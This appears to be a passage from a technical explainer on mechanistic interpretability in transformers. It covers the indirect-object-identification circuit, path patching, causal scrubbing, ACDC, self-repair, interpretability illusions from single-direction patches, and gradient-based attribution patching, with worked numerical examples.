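| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
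| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads send. They patched these heads' outputs with values from sentences that changed the names, the positions of the names, or both. The logit difference was 3.55 without a patch. It fell to 2.45 when the repeated name was an unrelated one, and to −0.99 when the first two names had swapped places. Over six such combinations, a simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

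logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, while t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. The S-inhibition heads therefore send the name movers mostly the position of "John", and to a lesser extent the identity of the name to avoid.

### How well the circuit holds up

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside the circuit at every token position, but left all the MLPs intact. The average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. The model fails at the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated, so the circuit explains what the attention heads do but does not explain what the MLPs contribute.

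A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because it may leave out a redundant route. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M. With F as the average logit difference, the gap

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every K in the circuit. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference of the model. The circuit is therefore missing something that the model can use.

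Minimality requires every component of the circuit to contribute to its performance. Removing a single name mover would be a poor test, because the others would compensate. For each component v, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a set K of other components such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the circuit's performance. Every component passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though this is a low bar. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to published circuits and finds that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little impact.

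Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, as a comparison with a simpler one shows. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less distinct heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their larger circuit did. The smaller circuit did much worse when they removed whole classes of heads, which is their main evidence for preferring the larger one.

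They also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

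All these scores are averages over 15 sentence templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that circuits for individual prompts in this task fall into recurring "prompt families". A circuit for the whole set may therefore blend several variants.

### From single connections to sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

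G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right because there are four paths through the network. Suppose a researcher thinks that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ writes. They can put the corrupted prompt x_c into that path alone and keep the clean prompt x_r in the other three:

f₁( f₀(x_c) + x_r ) + f₀(x_r) + x_r

If the hypothesis is right, the output does not change. For a larger hypothesis, the researcher lists all the important paths and feeds the corrupted prompt into every other path at once. The average change in the output is the unexplained effect, and

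proportion explained = 1 − (unexplained effect) / (effect of corrupting every path)

If corrupting every path changes the loss by 0.8 on average and corrupting only the supposedly unimportant ones changes it by 0.2, the hypothesis explains 75% of the effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to two induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, using ordinary web text. In the standard account of these heads, the query carries the current token, the key carries the token before the one to be copied, and the value carries the token to be copied. They scored this account on a scale where 0% is the result of corrupting every path through the two heads.

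| Paths treated as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Also routes for the same tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 favour words likely to recur | 73.5% |

They found the last addition by looking at which words the reduced model predicted worse than the original did. The connections in the standard account are real, but on ordinary text they left most of these heads' effect unexplained. This gap is hard to notice from attention patterns alone.

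They average the size of the change on each prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues compared two average scores, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would get a perfect faithfulness score. Both measures test only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. For example, if five identical components decide by majority vote, a hypothesis that includes any three of them has no unexplained effect.

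### Causal scrubbing

A set of paths specifies where information flows but not what the information is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test for hypotheses that cover both. The researcher draws a simple graph of the proposed algorithm and matches each step to a part of the model. The test then replaces activations in every way that should not hurt the model's performance if the hypothesis is correct.

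Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results, while component C and the third number are irrelevant. If so, then on the input (5, 6, 7), replacing A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4) should not change the output, because the first number is greater than 3 in both cases. Replacing C's value with its value on any other input should not change the output either.

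The procedure works backward from the output to the input. For each important component, it draws a random input on which the component's hypothesized step gives the same result, then does the same for the components further back. For the unimportant inputs to a component, it draws another random input without this restriction. After many repetitions, the researcher compares the model's average performance under these replacements with its normal performance. A large drop is evidence against the hypothesis.

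Redwood Research resamples activations instead of zeroing them because it is testing only the claim that a component carries no relevant information about the particular input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about what the important components represent. Path patching needs only two inputs per test, while causal scrubbing generally uses more.

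Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing checks only whether the model treats inputs as equivalent when the hypothesis does, so it would not distinguish a component that signals "greater than 3" from one that signals "at most 3". Redwood Research also applied it to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, and to induction heads. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers say they could validate which components and computations mattered but did not arrive at a fully specific or fully understandable hypothesis.

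### Why there are so many connections

Each component reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so every earlier component connects to every later one. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) expands each layer's input back to the start of the network to show that the number of connections, or edges, grows quadratically.

In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer can read only the embedding. A head in the last layer can read the embedding, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs, a total of 144 senders, and it can read each through its query, key or value. Over all heads, this gives 31,320 edges. The MLPs' inputs add 1,014 and the final output adds 157, for the total of 32,491 that Li and Janson report. A model with twice as many layers of the same kind would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many. There are far more complete routes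 from the embedding to the logits. Even if a head's three inputs count as one, each layer multiplies the number of routes by 26, which gives about 10¹⁷ over 12 layers.

### Automated search with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the complete graph and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries to remove the incoming edges one by one, starting with those from the latest layers. Removing an edge means giving it its value from the corrupted prompt. With G as the full model, H as the current graph and D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, ACDC removes the edge for good if

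D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

and otherwise keeps it. The threshold τ is the researcher's choice. Earlier removals stay in force, so each test takes place in a model that the search has already partly corrupted.

Conmy and colleagues first tested their algorithm, ACDC, by trying to recover circuits that other researchers had found by hand. One of these circuits explains why GPT-2 small, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges for this task. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

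ACDC's results on indirect object identification depended heavily on the threshold τ. At τ = 0.0575, it found nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the negative name movers. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and the resulting circuit included the negative name movers but also heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. No threshold is inherently correct, and without a circuit found by hand it would be hard to tell whether the extra heads are errors or discoveries.

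A different problem appears when a smaller model, with four attention layers, fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

| Circuit | Edges | Divergence from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
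| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, but both have a negative logit difference, which means that on average they give a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that either circuit performs the task.

ACDC has also produced new findings. On sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", it pointed to an MLP at the word "is" as an important step in predicting the right pronoun. The researchers then examined the heads' attention in normal runs and patched the paths through "is", and both checks supported the result.

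The search needs a forward pass over the prompts for every edge it tests. The nine-head result took only 8 minutes on one A100 GPU because Conmy and colleagues had not separated queries, keys and values. Some larger searches took several hours. Gradient methods avoid these separate passes by estimating every edge's effect at once, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes.

The order of the tests can also change the result. At an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a toy transformer. On the induction task, they got better circuits when they tested the heads within each layer in ascending order instead of the descending order they used elsewhere.

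## When patching results mislead

ACDC's difficulty with OR gates is one example of how ablation and patching can mislead. Later components may compensate for an altered component, the model may enter a state that no text would produce, and a patch along a single direction may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Researchers have also used patching to choose which layer to edit, but the results poorly predicted where an edit would work.

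### Later components that compensate

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, backup name movers take over when the main name movers are missing. The two kinds of head may differ less than their names suggest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text. They began to copy names on the original task too when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both kinds of head may respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove before it reaches the backup heads.

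McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. They measured the direct effect of every layer on the logit of the model's top prediction, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the direct effects again. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the top prediction's logit also lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

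A backup head and an MLP that partly erases a signal affect patching scores differently. Suppose head A contributes 1 to the score on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup head contributes 0.7 when A's contribution is missing but the rest of the clean information is present. The erasing MLP subtracts 70% of whatever A writes.

| Later component | Clean score | Drop from noising A | Rise from denoising A |
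|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup head | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Erasing MLP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A's direct effect is 1 in every row. Noising A gives 0.3 in both the backup-head and erasing-MLP rows, as would an ablation that removes A's contribution. Denoising avoids the backup problem here because the corrupted run lacks the information that activates the backup head. But neither denoising nor the normalised effect, which is 0.3/0.3 = 1, reveals the erasure. Only a comparison with A's direct effect shows that a later component cancels most of what A writes.

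Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored the other 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

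Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. In Pythia, a family of open models, the attention layer and the MLP in each layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation follows the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for those heads. If S is the factor by which the normalisation divides the residual stream in the ordinary run, and S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

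change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller scale, S′ instead of S, which amplifies everything that remains. For example, if the original logit is 15, the removed component's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 − 15 = −0.21 instead of −0.5.

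Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculated this on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%. Their discussion also gives 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The distortion is usually smaller for the logit difference, because the rescaling then applies only to the gap between two logits. For example, multiplying Wang and colleagues' average gap of 3.56 by 1.02 adds only 0.07.

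Individual neurons can also account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Freezing a fixed list of neurons would therefore not remove the problem.

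Models do not encounter ablations in ordinary use, so self-repair may be a by-product of something else. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and that many layers act to reduce its remaining error. A later head could then do the work of an ablated one. But they also report that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this as a general account.

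In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related process in models running normally. They compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, many pairs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, meaning the later layer partly reversed what the earlier one added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the removed direction, especially early in the model, though they caution that this response may come from a separate mechanism. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern of reversals, so it does not explain the backup heads in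 GPT-2 small.

Self-repair interferes less with finding important components than with measuring their exact effects. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually remain detectable after partial repair. A component near the threshold for importance can still be misclassified, and full repair would hide even an important component.

### States that no input produces

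Patching may create a combination of activations that no text would produce. The model was trained only on combinations that do occur, so its response to others is hard to predict. The risk depends on the replacement value. Noise and zeros can introduce values that the model never produces. With a matched prompt, the replacement is a value that the component produced in a nearly identical context, and only its combination with the other activations is new.

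Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise made the name movers divide their attention between the two names supports this ranking. Rushing and Nanda found more evidence when they ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the final normalisation amplified the remaining logits 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. The effect of zeroing differs between heads, and for at least one head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements changed the normalisation by similar amounts.

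Patching between matched prompts can also mislead by creating an activation that neither prompt produces. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, at (1, 1) on the clean prompt and (−1, −1) on the corrupted one. Copying only the first number from the corrupted run into the clean run gives (−1, 1). A neuron that outputs the second number minus the first when the result is positive, and 0 otherwise, outputs 0 on both prompts but 2 in the patched run. The patch would then show an effect that the neuron does not have in either ordinary run.

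*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods for such shifts. The first moves activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. The second uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The third is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions whose values can be swapped between prompts. The paper compared the distance between patched and natural activations with the distance between two sets of natural activations. The patched activations were further away under all three methods, even though such interventions can change the model's behaviour as intended. The distance alone does not prove that a result is wrong, because later layers may not be affected by the directions the activations moved in.

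### Patching a single direction

A component may carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its activation. If b is the activation in the run to be changed, a is the activation from the other prompt, and v is a vector of length 1, then

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The patch replaces b's component along v with a's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use v to carry the information.

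A two-dimensional example shows how patching can mislead. The horizontal component of the activation differs between the prompts, but later layers do not use it. The vertical component is always 0 on real inputs, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Let the two activations be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching from a into b along either direction alone does not affect the output. Patching along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 moves b to (0, 1). The prompts differ only in the horizontal component, but the patch also changes the vertical component, which affects the output.

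They also built a small network in which this pathway exactly reproduces the real one's effect. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which always equals x. The table shows what happens when values from a run on input 5 replace those in a run on input 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
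| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this problem in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find one direction along which patching would make the model behave as if the first two names were swapped. They searched among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the patch typically made the model prefer the wrong name.

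| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the ignored part is what the name movers' queries cannot read. Removing the ignored part made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. Patching the entire MLP activation even slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction does not show that the MLP learned to represent the order of the names. They expect the same problem in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

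Several of DAS's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They note that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good explanation may involve such a direction. In the small network, everyone accepts the third value as the real pathway. Wu and colleagues remove the part of it that the next matrix ignores. Patching with what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the real pathway would also count as an illusion.

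This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled, the vector gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the real pathway passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because the network has a single output and the part that affects it always points the same way. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test distinguishes real pathways from misleading ones.

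Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while they report about 85% for DAS in a study of another model. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes almost half of the logit difference would matter even if it rarely changed the answer on its own.

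Researchers still disagree about what counts as part of the mechanism. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other, in which case patching one of them would reveal structure that really exists. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out and have no general definition of a true explanation. They find it implausible that exact cancellation is a common design, and the result with random weights supports them. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the network that a method should be able to find. On either view, a successful patch along a direction does not by itself show that the direction has the same effect in an ordinary run.

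### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing results hardly predict which layer is best to edit. Meng and colleagues had successfully edited facts in the layers they found by causal tracing, which appeared to confirm the facts' location. Hase and colleagues explain that a successful edit in a traced layer is weak evidence because it does not show that stronger tracing effects lead to better edits, that the edit had to be in that layer, or that no other layer would have worked better.

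Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this finding. Meng and colleagues' method, called ROME, changes an MLP's output matrix W to

W′ = W + a bᵀ

The edited MLP adds (b·x) a to its usual output, where x is the vector of hidden activations. The vector b detects the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards the new answer, such as Rome. Because the edit adds a new association, the MLP need not have stored the old one.

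To test the link with misleading directions, they looked for changes along a single direction in the MLP's activations that imitated ROME's edits. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these changes closely matched the edits. They scored each change by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, an increase from 2% to 51% scores 0.49/0.98 = 0.5. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. This means a successful edit does not confirm where the fact was stored, although it still achieves its purpose of changing the model.

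These results refute the idea that tracing identifies the best layer to edit, but not the tracing measurements themselves. Tracing measures where clean activations restore the answer in a model whose weights are unchanged, and a layer can matter for recalling a fact without being the easiest place to overwrite it.

### Checks on a patching result

When a component scores low, a careful experimenter compares its total effect with its direct effect and records how the patch changes the direct effects of later components. Running the patch in both directions helps detect backups. Repeating it with the final normalisation frozen shows how much of the result comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation and using path patching to limit how far the model moves from its normal states. Resample ablation needs more than one replacement prompt. McGrath and colleagues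 used 15 because the effect varied considerably between prompts.

A direction found by optimisation needs further tests. The experimenter can patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, and repeat the search with random weights. They should also test the direction on new names and sentence templates, since Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when it trains on only a few names. The best evidence is independent knowledge of which components write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to their residual stream direction. This direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects which of the two names the name movers select, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

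If a patching result is meant to guide an edit, the experimenter should also make the same edit in layers where tracing found little effect, and test the edited model on related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also answer that the tower is in Italy.

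## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one gradient

Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for each component, which is impractical in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each one would take a separate run for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every patch from the gradient of the output score, which a single backward pass computes for all activations.

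### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the score with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. If the rate for one number is 0.5, raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the saliency map as the earliest gradient-based method. A saliency map ranks a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, by the size of their gradients. A slight change to a high-ranking pixel would alter the output more than the same change to a low-ranking one. But the ranking does not show how much a pixel contributes to the output, or what would happen if its value were very different.

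Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is worth almost ten times as much in the second investment. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. Each contribution is the gradient multiplied by the input.

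Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing an input. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that it is the linear estimate of the output's change relative to a baseline of zero. For a component inside a transformer, gradient times activation therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation. The estimate is exact if the model is linear, as in the investment example. Otherwise, as Ancona and colleagues show, the exact effect is the input times the average gradient between zero and the input's actual value, while gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual value.

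Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies this estimate to attention by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. On the sentences about Mary and John, the heads with the largest products included many that Wang and colleagues had found. Heads that attended strongly to irrelevant tokens scored low because the gradients there were small. The calculation needs no corrupted prompt, but without one it also picks up heads that help the model recognise that a name should come next.

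### From a gradient to the effect of a swap

A patch moves an activation to its value from another prompt instead of to zero. Let M(a) be the score as a function of the activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. In the notation of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion writes the score after the patch as a sum of terms in increasing powers of δ:

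M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the linear term, so the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

To calculate it, one multiplies each entry of the change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products. Suppose that a component's activation is (1, 3) in the run that receives the patch and (3, 2) in the other run. The change is (2, −1). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), then

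Δ̂ = 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2

Gradient times activation gives 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = −0.1 for the same component, which would make the component look unimportant. Its output has little effect compared with an output of zero, but the change in its output between the two prompts has a large effect.

The error comes from the terms the estimate leaves out, which vanish if the gradient stays constant as the activation moves from (1, 3) to (3, 2). If the gradient's first entry instead fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.2, its average over the move would be 0.35, and the true effect would be 2 × 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.9. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts these methods to neural networks that operate on graphs, notes that attribution patching approximates activation patching much as gradient times input approximates the effect of removing an input.

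The gradient always comes from the run that receives the patch. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of noising, so they use the gradient from the clean run and the change from clean to corrupted activations. Nanda estimates the effect of denoising, using the gradient from the corrupted run and the change from corrupted to clean activations. The gradients of the two runs usually differ, so reversing the sign of one estimate usually doesn't give the other.

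### Three passes for all components

A forward pass on each prompt provides every activation, and subtracting one set from the other gives every δ. One backward pass provides all the gradients, because the chain rule computes the gradient at layer 5 from the gradient at layer 6, which it computes from the gradient at layer 7, and so on. Computing the gradient for the earliest activation therefore also produces the gradients for all later ones, and the researcher only has to save them.

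Exact patching needs a separate run for each patch. Patching one head changes the inputs to later components, so the result does not show what patching another head alone would have done. Attribution patching can estimate all the patches together because its gradients all come from the same unpatched run.

Nanda, who developed the method in a project at Anthropic in early 2022, estimates that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation.

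Estimates within a layer are also additive. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each token position. Summing estimates across layers is not meaningful, because the gradient for an early head already includes its influence through later heads.

Nanda found that, on the sentences about Mary and John, the estimates for GPT-2 small were close to the exact effects for head outputs and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights. The estimates were also good for whole layers other than the first MLP, but poor for the first MLP and the full residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once.

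### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method from components to the connections between them. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, edge attribution patching combines the change in the sender's output with the gradient at the receiver's input:

score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

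where L is the output score in the clean run. Take the earlier chain of components, in which B and C each pass on half of what they receive, and let A's output change from 4 to 2.

| Edge | Change in A | Gradient at the receiver | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| A to B | −2 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| A to C | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The gradient at B's input is 0.75 because B passes on half of what it receives, and each unit of B's output adds 1 to the score directly and another 0.5 through C. The three estimates exactly match the drops that path patching measured, but only because the chain is linear.

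A receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a small change to that input has the same effect whichever sender it comes from. All edges into a receiver therefore share one gradient. Estimating the effects of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small requires only the changes in 157 senders and the gradients at 445 receiver inputs, which all come from the same three passes.

To find a circuit, Syed and colleagues average each edge's absolute score over many pairs of prompts and keep the k edges with the highest averages. They compute the scores from task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. They cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run, which Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. That divergence has its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

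They tested the method on three tasks whose circuits researchers had found by hand: the sentences about Mary and John, the Python documentation task, and completing a range of years. For each value of k, they recorded what share of the published circuit's edges the method found and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence did better on the third.

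The scores also had the expected signs. On the sentences about Mary and John, corrupting edges from the name movers mostly had a negative estimated effect, and corrupting edges from the negative name movers mostly had a positive one. Only six edges outside the published circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. But Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

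### Useful rankings with wrong values

Syed and colleagues expected accurate estimates to explain these results, so they compared the estimated and exact effects of the edges in the small model for the documentation task. The R² was only 0.27, so a straight-line fit to the estimates explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects. The line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were on average about twice as large as they should have been. They did not repeat the comparison on GPT-2 small, where patching every edge exactly would have taken too much compute.

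A weak correlation and a useful ranking are compatible, because choosing a circuit requires only that important edges score higher than unimportant ones. Take six invented edges:

| Edge | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The R² is 0.28, mainly because the estimate for edge 2 is five times too large. Keeping the three highest estimates still selects the three edges with the largest effects, and doubling every estimate would not change that selection. However, the estimates rank edges 1 and 2 in the wrong order and make edge 2 look eight times as important as edge 1.

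In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) need edge scores only to select edges. To find where a model handles one attribute of a prompt, such as the name of the subject, they build pairs of prompts that differ in that attribute, average the scores over the pairs, and keep the top edges.

The accuracy of the ranking depends on the model, so a good match in one model doesn't justify trusting the estimates in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects across the layers of two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946 for the values and 0.972 for the ranks. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero.

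### Screening and verification

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and exact patching for checking them. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They estimate every component's effect, then patch the components exactly, starting with the largest absolute estimate, until they reach their compute budget. They call the exact patches verification. In the table above, verifying three edges would replace the estimates of 0.5, 4.0 and 0.4 with the correct values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

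Verification removes false positives, which are components with a high estimate but little real effect. Some arise because Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over prompts. A head with effects of 1 and −1 on different prompts therefore gets an estimate of about 1, even though its effects cancel out. Running an exact patch on each pair of prompts reveals the mistake.

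A component that fails verification may still deserve attention. Nanda observed that gradients can flag a head even if later backup heads would compensate for its loss. The exact patch then shows little effect because it includes the backups' full response, which the linear estimate does not capture.

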